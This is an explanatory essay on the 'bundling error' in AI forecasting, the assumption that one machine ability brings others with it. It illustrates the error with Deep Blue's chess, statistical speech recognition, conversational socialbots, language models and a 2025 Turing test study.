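# The bundling error: expecting one AI ability to bring others with it

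## What is the mistake, and how did chess reveal it?

People make the bundling error when they forecast artificial intelligence (AI) and assume that the arrival of one ability means others will arrive too, without separate evidence that the abilities come together. For example, a computer wins at chess, and observers conclude that machines able to plan, converse or run a company must be coming soon. This reasoning is a mistake even when the other abilities do soon follow, as they sometimes do.

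Chess is the clearest early case, because researchers wrote down what they expected of it long before any machine played well. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, pioneers of AI who had written a chess program of their own, suggested that whoever built a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellect. This was a natural thought, because good players plan ahead, weigh alternatives and learn from their losses, and those habits are useful almost everywhere. Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* entry, but it took forty.

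The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was much less optimistic about chess, for a closely related reason. In his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he predicted that no program built only for chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought some program might one day do so, but it would be a generally intelligent program that happened to play chess, with moods like a person's. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, quotes the reply Hofstadter imagined such a program giving to someone who offered it a game: "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." Although Simon expected champion chess early and Hofstadter expected it late, if at all, both tied it to the rest of the intellect.

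### How Deep Blue won

In May 1997 Deep Blue, a chess computer built at IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in a six-game match. It could do this without being able to understand poetry. *Deep Blue*, a paper by its builders Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), describes a machine that searched through possible continuations and scored the positions at the end of them, both on an enormous scale.

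From the position on the board, the machine generates its legal moves, the opponent's legal replies, its own replies to those, and so on, forming a branching tree. The tree is far too large to follow to the end of the game, so the machine stops at some depth and gives each position there a numerical score. It then works backward, keeping the branch with the best score on its own turns and assuming the opponent will choose the branch that is worst for the machine. It plays the first move of the resulting line.

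Deep Blue ran this procedure on 480 purpose-built chips controlled by a 30-processor IBM computer. In its longer searches during the match, it averaged 126 million positions a second. In three minutes it could examine every line about twelve half-moves deep (a half-move is a single move by one side), and it followed forcing sequences further. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) uses a rounder figure for the machine, comparing Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second with Kasparov's two, a gap that shows Kasparov was choosing his moves in a different way.

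Each chip scored a position by adding up the values of the features it recognized. It could recognize roughly 8,000, from a particular piece on a particular square to the state of the pawns around a king. One table dealt only with rooks on files, the columns of the board, with values that depended on whether an enemy pawn stood on the file, what blocked the rook's path, how many rooks the side had there and how near the file was to the center. A refinement gave a rook about half the usual credit when the pawn in front of it was in a position to capture, and Campbell and colleagues report that this was critical in the second game. The team created and tuned most of the features and their values by hand. It also supplied an opening book of about 4,000 positions, compiled mainly by the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, along with statistics from 700,000 earlier games and complete tables for endings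 with five or fewer pieces.

Deep Blue's design helps explain why its skill at chess brought no other abilities with it. An earlier version had lost to Kasparov 4 to 2 in 1996. Before the rematch, the team more than doubled the number of chips, but it judged the search good enough and spent most of its time on the scoring of positions. It added knowledge about rooks, pawns and kings, which is of no use outside chess. Even the part of the chip that generated moves was an eight-by-eight grid of circuits, laid out like a chessboard.

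Search is the more general half of the method, but it depends heavily on the game's structure. The rules of chess list every legal move, both players see the whole board, and every game ends in an indisputable result. In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, the roboticist calls this a closed world and contrasts it with a road, where a driver may meet a blizzard or a sheet of styrofoam in the wind. John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, made the narrower point, quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, that chess programs depend on the limited effective branching of the move tree. When the branches multiply too fast, a machine can't look far enough ahead for the scores to mean much.

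Writing after Kasparov beat Deep Blue in 1996, Davis listed what the program lacked. It could not say whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one, or answer the question "What is checkmate?" It could only produce the next move. Davis thought the match had proved Hofstadter right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had stepped outside the game, found where the program was weak and aimed his play there. A year later, Kasparov's ability to abstract was not enough to win. Davis had allowed for this possibility, and held that the ability would remain worth far more than any chess result. He may well have been right about its value, but the 1996 match could no longer serve as evidence that a champion needs it.

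Hofstadter was later unimpressed by Deep Blue. He says in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* that it plays very good chess, but that we learn nothing from it about how Kasparov sees a board.

### Three forms of the error

A capability, or ability, is something a system can do reliably over a stated range of conditions. A milestone is a dated, checkable achievement. Deep Blue's victory was a milestone, but on its own it did not quite establish the capability of beating any human player. Brooks recalls much controversy over whether IBM had built a general chess program or a machine for beating Kasparov's style in particular. The doubts lasted until the early 2000s, when chess programs had become good enough to beat anybody.

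A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. The AI researcher François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, credits benchmarks with much of the field's progress, because they are easy to repeat and the same for everyone. He also warns that people who optimize for one score take shortcuts on everything the score leaves out. On Kaggle, a site that hosts prediction contests, winning models are often so specialized to the contest that nobody can use them on the real problem behind it. Benchmark names make the problem worse. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, points to tests with titles such as "Reading Comprehension Dataset". When a system beat the human score on one of these, journalists wrote headlines saying that computers were getting better than people at reading, although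 the test covered a very limited version of reading. People can therefore misjudge ability A itself, even before they consider whether it brings ability B with it.

The step from A to B takes three forms, and they need different answers.

One argument for expecting AI abilities to come together is based on people. Anyone who can do A can usually do B, so a machine that does A can do B, or soon will. The premise is often true. A person who can summarize a contract aloud can almost always answer a question about it. But this is a fact about how abilities cluster in humans, who all have the same basic brain structure, a childhood and a need to manage daily life. A machine has none of these, so applying the premise to it takes a further argument.

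Another form of the mistake is to argue that A requires general intelligence, meaning the ability to do most mental tasks that people can do, so a machine that does A must have it. Hofstadter's speculation about chess depended on this premise. The logic is valid but the premise was false, and nobody could show that conclusively until a machine had done A without general intelligence. The same premise can also mislead in the opposite direction. Someone who believes that champion chess requires general intelligence, and that general intelligence is far away, will conclude that champion chess is far away too. They will be surprised when a machine achieves it, and may then be far too impressed.

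The remaining form of the error is to give a whole package of abilities one arrival date. Mitchell quotes a 1958 *New York Times* report that the US Navy expected the perceptron, a forerunner of today's neural networks, to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. She also quotes Mark Zuckerberg, who in 2015 set Facebook the goal of passing human level in vision, hearing, language and general cognition within five to ten years. People can make this kind of forecast without a milestone to prompt it. Anyone who asks "When will human-level AI arrive?" already assumes that there will be one arrival.

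### What one milestone is worth

A small calculation shows the size of the mistake. Suppose ability A has a 60% chance of arriving by a certain year. B has a 30% chance of arriving by then if A does, and a 10% chance if A does not. These last two figures are conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event assuming that another has or has not happened. Multiplying the probabilities gives the chance of each combination of A and B arriving or not.

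| | B arrives | B does not arrive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A arrives | 18% | 42% | 60% |
| A does not arrive | 4% | 36% | 40% |
| Total | 22% | 78% | 100% |

The chance of getting both is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. Adding the 4% chance of B without A gives a 22% chance of getting B. Someone who bundles the two abilities gives the pair the same 60% chance as A, which is more than three times the correct figure. The most probable outcome in the table is A without B, at 42%, which is what happened with chess.

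Now suppose that A arrives. The forecast for B should rise from 22% to 30%. A is evidence for B, but weak evidence, because it multiplies the odds on B by only about one and a half. The bundler instead raises the forecast to near certainty. If the year had passed without A, the forecast for B should have dropped to 10%, so in this example A's absence would have been somewhat more informative than its arrival.

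All of this depends on the gap between the two conditional figures. If the 30% were 90%, B would stand at 58% in advance and the pair at 54%, so the bundler's 60% would be a decent approximation. Some pairs of abilities are surely like that. The arithmetic doesn't support general pessimism either, because a forecaster who sees A arrive and leaves B at 22% has also made a mistake, though a smaller one. The bundler's mistake is to leave out the conditional figure, and so never have to say what evidence supports it.

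### Why the inference fails for machines

The oldest name for the error is the "first-step fallacy". The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a persistent critic of AI research, made it well known. In the version Mitchell quotes, the fallacy is the belief that researchers have been moving along a continuum toward real AI ever since their first programs, so any improvement, however small, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

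Dreyfus also questions whether an early success leads toward the goal. Calling it a first step assumes that later steps lead on from it, but climbing a hill gives no assurance of reaching the sky. In terms of the calculation above, he set the two conditional figures equal, so that A was no evidence for B. That seems too strong. The monkey is funny because everyone already knows that trees don't lead to the moon, but in AI nobody knew beforehand which methods would lead further and which would stop. The analogy is a good argument against certainty but a weak one against a modest increase in confidence.

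Mitchell makes the continuum the first of four fallacies that she blames for AI's cycles of enthusiasm and disappointment, and she gives examples of people in and around the field talking this way. People praised Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution. IBM described Watson, its question-answering system, as "a first step into cognitive systems". GPT-3, a language model (a system trained to predict text) that OpenAI released in 2020, was described as a "step toward general intelligence". These three systems have very little method in common. Watson came after Deep Blue but was also called a first step, which hints that the speakers were not measuring progress along a single path.

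She follows Dreyfus in naming common sense as the obstacle that recurs along the supposed continuum. The second fallacy she describes helps explain why people overlook it. Seeing, walking and chatting feel effortless, so people assume they are simple, while chess feels hard and so seems more advanced. For machines the order has often been the reverse, an observation known as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Someone who ranks tasks by human effort will conclude that a machine that has managed the hard one can already do the easy ones.

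Brooks (2017), in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, lists confusing performance with competence as one of the seven. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) summarizes competence as the ability to redirect the expertise on display into related tasks. When people hear that a system has performed a task, they credit it with the general competence they would expect of a person who performed it. People use this rule on each other every day, and it works. Brooks's favorite illustration is a photograph that a Google program captioned "A group of young people playing a game of Frisbee". New Savanna (2020) reproduces a passage in which he says the caption seemed miraculous even to AI researchers. A person who could write that caption would also know a good deal about games, parks and weather, but the caption was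 no evidence that the program did.

Brooks (2015) had made the point about chess two years earlier, in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, and it is sharper there because the gap is within chess itself. Programs play chess better than any human being, yet are nowhere near human competence at it. A strong player can explain why a certain kind of move is good and teach it to somebody else. A program chooses a move only because it leads to a part of the search tree where the opponent has worse options, and it can help a student only as a sparring partner. Brooks found the same gap in the image-labeling systems of the day. One of them could label a picture as a baby with a stuffed toy, but it might give the same label to a grotesque collage of baby parts, and it was no help to a robot that had to pick the baby up. He noted that researchers were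 already working on spatial structure, and that nobody knew how hard it would be. Later image systems did learn to outline the objects in a picture, but this came from work on that problem, not as a by-product of labeling.

Brooks then went further than his argument allows. He concluded that fears of runaway AI were "not even remotely well grounded", and compared them to expecting warp drives because internal combustion engines had improved. But a caption doesn't show whether broad competence is near or far away. *Roboticist Rodney Brooks on generative AI hype* quotes his view that people who meet a fluent machine assume it can reason like a person, and therefore that it can do any white-collar job. This describes the inference very well, but Brooks also went too far with language models. In his essay on the three laws, he asserts that they "cannot reason at all", which later models have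 proved wrong.

Chollet explains why we can safely infer other abilities from chess skill in a person but not in a program. Nobody is born knowing chess or with a talent for chess alone. A person who plays at a high level must have acquired the skill over a lifetime, using a general ability to learn that could also have been used to acquire many other skills. A program's makers can instead put the knowledge in directly or supply practically unlimited training data, and so produce as much skill as they like in a system with no power to generalize. Deep Blue, with its hand-tuned features and its grandmaster's opening book, is close to a pure case of this.

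Chollet concludes that "there is no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", unless X is itself the task of acquiring new skills across a broad range. This follows partly from his definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, and someone who defines intelligence by results will not accept it. Under either definition, an observer who wants to know what else to expect from a system should ask how it acquired the skill it has. There is little reason to expect other abilities if its builders supplied most of that skill, and more reason if the system learned it quickly from modest experience.

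Some people have long complained that all of this is just moving the goalposts. The writer Pamela McCorduck described a chorus of critics who respond to every success of AI by denying that it was thinking. Another author whom Chollet quotes says that people would consider him very bright if he beat the world chess champion, and asks why they don't think the same of the machine. Chollet answers that the complaint confuses a process with its product, because the intelligence that went into making Deep Blue belonged to the engineers and grandmasters. This seems right about Deep Blue, although the complaint has some force against anyone who names a test in advance and then drops it without giving a reason once a machine passes. Those who gave up chess as a test did have a reason, which was that they could see how the machine had passed it.

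### What did carry over

Mitchell's critics think she underrates how much one success in AI has helped with the next. An online reply to her, *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, agrees that chess is far narrower than general intelligence but objects that narrow results generalize a little. Once researchers could handle chess, they could adapt the techniques to other problems that involve searching a tree of moves. The reviewer says this is why the company DeepMind got so quickly from AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, to MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess, the Japanese game shogi and dozens of Atari video games without being given the rules.

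The objection is fair, since a general training method did carry over from AlphaGo to MuZero. But skill at one game did not carry over to another. DeepMind trained the program afresh on each game, and a network trained on Go could not play Atari. The method also suited only problems where a score measures how well the machine is doing and practice takes very little time or effort. Success at one such game was strong evidence that the method would work on the next, but much weaker evidence that it would work on housework.

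The objection also fits AlphaGo better than Deep Blue. Nineteen years passed between Kasparov's defeat and AlphaGo's victory, and in that time researchers had to replace hand-made scoring with neural networks that learned to judge positions. They kept tree search but dropped the tables about rooks.

The reviewer's other objection concerns GPT-3, which he or she calls "kinda general". As a deliberately rough estimate, the reviewer supposes that chess-like tasks are 0.001% of what a general intelligence should be able to do, and puts GPT-3 at 1%. GPT-3 would then cover 1,000 times as much as a chess program, and a general intelligence would cover 100 times as much as GPT-3, so GPT-3 is closer to general intelligence than to chess when the gaps are measured in factors of ten. The reviewer more or less admits that the percentages are guesses. A bigger problem is that the comparison places chess,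 GPT-3 and general intelligence on a single scale, and Mitchell disputes that such a scale exists.

A better argument for the same conclusion doesn't depend on the scale. GPT-3 could write stories, translate, answer questions and attempt a new task after seeing a few examples. These abilities arrived in a bundle, from a single course of training with no separate engineering for each. Chollet's question is how the system acquired its skills. Nobody wrote them in by hand, but the model was trained on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes, so some of its apparent flexibility may only reflect how much that text covered.

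Even so, the reviewer accepts that the first-step fallacy is real. On this account, researchers fit their methods closely to one task and then expect progress to continue at the same rate, when they should expect diminishing returns. The remaining disagreement is about degree. If A and B are both tasks that a language model does in text, the 30% in the earlier example is probably too low. If B is instead carrying a tray across a crowded room, 30% may be about right or too high. Researchers can narrow this down for the text tasks by checking whether models that score well on one test also score well on the rest.

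## Why did speech recognition arrive without conversation?

Speech recognition, the conversion of spoken words into text, reached roughly human accuracy in 2016, when no machine could keep up a chat for twenty minutes. Many researchers had concluded that a machine would have to understand speech before it could transcribe it. A chess program can ignore everything outside the board, but speech recognition looked much harder to separate from the rest of the mind, because people talk about everything and slur or drop much of what they say. If those researchers had been right, accurate transcription would have arrived more or less together with conversation, since a machine that understands what people say is most of the way to answering them.

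### The belief that a machine must understand what it hears

In 1969, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, the laboratory of the American telephone company AT&T, published a letter titled "Whither Speech Recognition?" in an acoustics journal. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015), a retrospective that borrows his title, reports that Pierce argued people hear very little of what others say and fill in most of it from memory. On a noisy train, a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent foreign speaker cannot. Pierce inferred that a machine able to type whatever anyone said would need "an intelligence and a knowledge of language comparable to those of a native speaker". He saw no prospect of building one, called the research a waste of money and allowed only that a few narrow uses might be possible. Bell Labs stopped its work on speech recognition and resumed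 it some years later under a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

Pierce believed that transcription required general intelligence, much as Hofstadter later believed about champion chess. There was good evidence that people rely on context. Telephone companies had long tested their equipment by having listeners write down nonsense syllables, and Samuel (1975), in *Artificial Intelligence, Speech Recognition and other Esoteric Uses of Computers*, notes that even trained operators scored surprisingly low on the best equipment. In an experiment by Dennis Klatt and Kenneth Stevens, experts tried to read speech from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. They got about a quarter of the phonetic transcription wrong when they had only the picture, but identified 96% of the words once they could use their knowledge of vocabulary, grammar and meaning.

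These results show that sound alone is not enough. Pierce's argument also depended on the claim that the missing information has to come from understanding, which the results don't establish. Nobody in 1969 knew how much of ordinary speech a machine could recover from sound and grammar, or from some simpler substitute for meaning.

ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, accepted Pierce's premise when it began the next large project in 1971. It named the five-year program "speech understanding", and EBSCO puts the budget at $15 million. Samuel, who had written an early checkers program, explained the name in his 1975 talk. He said earlier work had failed partly because computers were too slow, but also because researchers had concentrated on recognition when the real problem was understanding. The new programs used the subject and the neighboring words to guess what the speaker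 might be saying, then checked the guess against the sound.

The program's planners set unusually specific goals. A system had to accept connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a restricted grammar, and get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Reddy reports that Harpy, a system his group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in September 1976, beat these targets. Harpy used a vocabulary of 1,011 words to handle spoken requests for documents. It got 3% of the words wrong and the meaning wrong 5% of the time, and it ran about ten times as fast as the planners had asked. Reddy calls this one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true on time and within budget.

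But Harpy met the goals with little that anyone would call understanding. *The Harpy speech recognition system* (Lowerre, 1976) describes a program that held its knowledge as a fixed network of states. Each path through the network represented one sentence that the grammar allowed, together with its pronunciation. The program compared the incoming sound with stored templates as it searched the network, keeping only the few best paths at each point, a technique known as beam search. Whatever the speaker said, Harpy could output only sentences its builders had allowed for.

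Harpy's low error rate is therefore weak evidence of how well it would handle freer speech. It passed a test of "speech understanding" because the test limited what it had to understand. The same group's Hearsay-II was meant to handle sentences that did not fit a predefined language. It got about 16% of sentences wrong with Harpy's simple grammar and about 42% with a more complex one.

### How recognizers used word counts instead

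A group formed at IBM in 1972 took a different approach. In its 2014 award to Robert Mercer, a member of the group, the Association for Computational Linguistics says that the researchers had no background in linguistics and favored probability and information theory over a linguistic understanding of speech (ACL, 2014). They treated a spoken sentence as a message that had passed through a noisy channel, and tried to work out the most probable original.

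Jelinek (1994), in *Training and Search Methods for Speech Recognition*, puts the problem in one line: given the acoustic data A, find the word sequence W that was most likely to have caused it. That means choosing the W with the highest P(W | A), the probability of the words given the sound. This is hard to estimate directly, so the recognizer uses Bayes' rule:

P(W | A) = P(A | W) × P(W) / P(A)

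P(A), the overall probability of the sound, is the same for every candidate sentence, so leaving it out does not change which candidate wins. The recognizer picks the W that maximizes

P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound. The second is the probability that anyone would say those words. Researchers can estimate the two separately, the first from transcribed recordings and the second from ordinary text alone.

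The standard illustration is that "recognize speech" and "wreck a nice beach" sound nearly alike when spoken quickly. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose company sold dictation systems, used it to open his 1996 chapter on HAL, the talking computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Suppose a speaker has just said "how to", and the recognizer gives the next sounds a probability of 0.03 if the words were "wreck a nice beach" and 0.02 if they were "recognize speech".

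IBM's method estimated P(W) by counting how often each run of three words appeared in a large body of text, which gave the probability of each word based on the two before it. In an invented example, "how to" appears 10,000 times and "recognize" follows it 50 times, a probability of 0.005. "Speech" follows "to recognize" 2% of the time, so the probability of "recognize speech" after "how to" is 0.005 × 0.02, or 1 in 10,000. For "wreck a nice beach", "wreck" follows "how to" once in 10,000 times, "a" follows "to wreck" 20% of the time, "nice" follows "wreck a" 1% of the time and "beach" follows "a nice" 0.5% of the time, which multiplies to 1 in a billion.

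| After "how to" | P(sound given words) | P(words) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognize speech | 0.02 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in a million |
| wreck a nice beach | 0.03 | 1 in a billion | 3 in 100 billion |

"Recognize speech" is about 67,000 times more likely, although it matches the sound less well. Now suppose the speaker had said "the storm will" first instead. "Wreck" might follow those words 1% of the time, which raises the probability of "wreck a nice beach" to 1 in 10 million, while that of "recognize speech" might drop to 1 in a billion. With the same sounds, "wreck a nice beach" is now 150 times more likely.

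The recognizer uses counts of which words follow which, and it looks back only two words, so mentioning the storm one sentence earlier would have made no difference. This is usually enough to choose between two similar sounds without understanding what a storm or a beach is.

Making this work took much more engineering. Many valid three-word sequences never appear in the text used for counting. If the recognizer gave them a probability of zero, it would get the sentence wrong whenever somebody said one. *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009) describes the IBM group's first solution, which was to blend three frequencies: how often a word follows the previous two, how often it follows the previous one, and how often it occurs at all. To model sound, the group represented each word as a chain of states, each with its own probabilities of producing various short stretches of sound,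 and adjusted those probabilities to fit recordings. No computer could score every possible sentence, so later systems dropped unpromising candidates during the search. That method came from Harpy, so some of the ARPA work did carry over.

IBM's early tests showed that a machine could transcribe speech without understanding it. The company's speech recognition group generated test sentences from an artificial grammar, and speakers read them aloud in a soundproofed room. Most of the sentences, such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol," made no sense to anybody. In about 1978 the group moved on to real office correspondence with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. By 1984 it had a system that ran in close to real time if the speaker had trained it on their own voice and paused between words.

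Even these researchers thought word counts were a stopgap. Jelinek recalls that they were "sure" an approach based on grammar would do better, and that they paid for a large collection of hand-analyzed sentences to develop it. They also hoped that adding the parts of speech of earlier words would improve the predictions, but it didn't.

So Pierce was right that a recognizer needs knowledge of the language as well as sound, but wrong about the kind of knowledge. A later criticism, MIT Technology Review's *communication breakdown*, made nearly the same mistake. It argued that continuous speech recognition seems to resist being broken down into features and rules, and that no explicit theory of listening would ever exist. The first claim has proved fairly accurate. But the statistical recognizers didn't need an explicit theory, because their builders estimated the probabilities from data.

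### Parity in transcription, and twenty minutes of chat

Progress on natural conversation was slow. In *Speech recognition technology*, Levinson (1995) argued that the gap between machines and people was far wider than his colleagues believed, and that closing it would take a revolution in thinking rather than the steady improvements they were counting on. Error rates from the time supported him on the size of the gap. Systems had recently been getting about 70% of the words wrong on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone calls between strangers. A 1995 paper quoted in Language Log's *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016) described an error rate of about 50% as a significant improvement.

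Twenty-one years later, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) reported in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that Microsoft's system made slightly fewer errors than professional transcribers. They used word error rate, which is the number of words wrong, missing or added in a transcript, as a share of the words spoken. They measured the human rate by adding the test recordings, without comment, to the batch that Microsoft sent to a commercial transcription company every week. One person typed each recording and a second corrected it. The recordings came from Switchboard and from CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.

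Within months a group at IBM had its own transcribers take the same test, and they did better. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) concluded that machines could reach human parity on Switchboard but had not yet, and called parity on CallHome "a distant dream".

| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
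| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's transcribers | 5.1% | 6.8% |

The dispute was about how careful the human transcribers used for comparison should be. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work on similar recordings in which very careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words, and quick ones on 9.6%. Microsoft had matched professionals doing routine work, which was a real achievement but a smaller one than hearing as well as a person can. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* also explains the gap on CallHome by noting that almost all the training recordings were conversations between strangers, and systems trained on them did badly on the looser talk of families. Microsoft's group returned to its results in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), and began by conceding that the human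 error rate is not fixed.

Xiong and colleagues found that the machine and the transcribers made much the same kinds of mistakes, except in how they handled "uh-huh" and "um". These words hardly matter in a transcript, but anyone taking part in a conversation has to tell them apart, because "uh-huh" means "go on" and "um" means "wait".

The linguist Geoffrey Pullum, commenting on the Language Log post, admitted that in the 1980s he had got the order backward. He had expected computers to work out the literal meaning of typed sentences within about a decade. He thought they would need forty or fifty years to transcribe connected speech, and would never do it without help from syntax and meaning. He wrote that the speech engineers had managed it without any syntactic analysis. Pullum had in effect assumed that a machine able to transcribe speech would almost certainly be able to understand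 it.

Microsoft was sometimes careful to distinguish recognizing speech from understanding it. The company wrote in its announcement that the next frontier was to move from recognition to understanding, and Harry Shum, who led its AI research, thought it would be much longer before computers could grasp the real meaning of what people said. But Shum also said that the result would help Cortana, the company's voice assistant, "making a truly intelligent assistant possible". Better transcription made assistants less irritating but not intelligent, and Microsoft withdrew Cortana from Windows in 2023.

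In September 2016, a few weeks before Microsoft's announcement, Amazon launched the Alexa Prize, a contest in which university teams built programs to chat with users of Alexa, its voice assistant. The goal was a coherent and engaging 20-minute conversation about popular subjects, with an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. The contest tested conversation directly, because Amazon supplied the speech recognition and teams could concentrate on deciding what to say. Amazon announced these results for the winners of the first four contests.

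| Final | Winning team | Average rating (of 5) | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | University of Washington | 3.17 | 10 min 22 s |
| 2018 | University of California, Davis | 3.10 | 9 min 59 s |
| 2020 | Emory University | 3.81 | 7 min 37 s |
| 2021 | Czech Technical University | 3.28 | 14 min 14 s |

No winner reached either target. The judges changed from year to year, so small differences mean little, but neither column shows much of a trend. The best-rated program had the shortest conversations. In 2021, five years after machines had matched professional transcribers on Switchboard, the best socialbot (Amazon's name for these programs) still fell almost six minutes short.

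### Conversation came from predicting text

The ability to converse came from a part of the speech recognizer that did not process sound. Jelinek (2009) says that the IBM group coined the term "language model" for its estimate of P(W), the probability of the words. The recognizer used this estimate to choose between words that sound alike. But a program that can estimate which word comes next can also write, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word and adding it to the text.

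Text generated from IBM's three-word counts turns to gibberish after a line or so, because the program uses only the last two words to choose the next. Xiong and colleagues were already using neural networks that could in principle draw on all the earlier words. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a type of network that was better at using distant words and much quicker to train. OpenAI then trained larger and larger transformers on text from the internet. Some representation of what a text is about helps a network predict the next word, whether the text is an argument, a recipe or a customer complaint. Nobody had to specify this representation, because it came from training on prediction at a scale the IBM group could not have considered.

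A program trained only to predict text will continue a question, but not necessarily answer it. An early language model might well have followed one question with four more, as in a quiz. OpenAI therefore trained its models further on examples of good replies and on people's ratings of the models' own replies. It released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. ChatGPT was the first system of this kind to reach a mass audience, and people soon had typed conversations with it that lasted far longer than 20 minutes.

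Language models began as half of a speech recognizer, so a defender of bundling could say, with some justification, that speech recognition did lead to conversation. But the language model was the more general half, and the error rates on Switchboard also depended heavily on the other half, the modeling of sound. Watching those rates fall would have told people almost nothing about when conversation would arrive. The socialbots of 2017 and 2018 had excellent recognition, but it did not make them better at conversation. How well programs predicted text was the more useful indicator.

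Several other abilities came with conversation, or slightly before it:

- **Summarizing.** In February 2019 OpenAI found that GPT-2 would produce a rough summary of an article if the researchers added "TL;DR:" (internet slang for "too long; didn't read") at the end.
- **Translation.** GPT-2 could barely do it. GPT-3, in 2020, translated French and German into English quite well after seeing a few examples. Google had been offering neural translation since 2016, but from a system built for the purpose.
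- **Coding.** GPT-3 solved none of the 164 short programming problems in a test OpenAI published in 2021. Codex, a version that the company had trained further on public computer code, solved 29% of them on its first attempt.

Coding shows how hard it can be to tell whether one ability came with others. The method was the same and much of the training was shared, but OpenAI had to supply a great deal of code before the ability was useful.

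Other abilities common to all fluent people came later. GPT-3 could write a passable news story in 2020, but without a calculator it got only 29% of two-digit multiplications right. Accuracy also lagged behind fluency. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Spoken conversation at a natural pace, with interruptions, arrived in 2024, when OpenAI built a model that took in and produced sound directly. In October 2024 Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer by looking at the screen and moving the cursor. It completed 15% of the tasks on a standard test, where people complete more than 70%. Language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students, until July 2025.

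Someone who tried ChatGPT in its first week and expected it to be good at everything a well-spoken person can do would have been wrong about most of this list, but only for a few years. These delays are much shorter than the nineteen years between Deep Blue and AlphaGo. The evidence here is much stronger against bundling transcription with conversation than against bundling one text task with another.

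### The Turing test as a test of everything at once

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if it could pass for a person in typed conversation. An interrogator exchanges messages with a human and a machine, and tries to tell which is which. Conversation was attractive as a test because Turing thought the questions could cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", so a machine would need arithmetic, poetry, chess and common sense to pass. The test was meant to cover all these abilities together, and for decades many people thought that passing it would mark the arrival of human-level AI.

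Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 games of the three-party Turing test with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Each participant was sometimes the interrogator and sometimes the human witness. Interrogators had five minutes to chat with a human and a machine simultaneously on a split screen, then had to decide which was the human.

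The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Meta's Llama 3.1, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. ELIZA was a check that interrogators weren't just guessing. GPT-4.5 and Llama each played under two sets of instructions. The basic set told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some background, such as recent news. The second set added the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this persona after trying five sets of instructions on seven models.

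| Machine | Judged to be the human | Undergraduates | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

A machine that people can't tell from a human should win about half the time. GPT-4.5 with the persona won significantly more than half the time in both groups, so interrogators found it more convincing than the actual people. Llama with the persona was statistically indistinguishable from the actual people overall. This is a clear pass, and stronger than Turing forecast. He expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would still be right up to 70% of the time after five minutes. Against GPT-4.5 with the persona, interrogators were right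 27% of the time.

But the table is hard to read as a ranking of intelligence. GPT-4.5 is the same model with or without the persona, with the same command of arithmetic and history, yet adding a paragraph about slang doubled its score. GPT-4o, which could translate, summarize and write working programs, did no better than a chatbot from the 1960s that could do none of these things. Whether a system passed or failed was therefore poor evidence of what else it could do.

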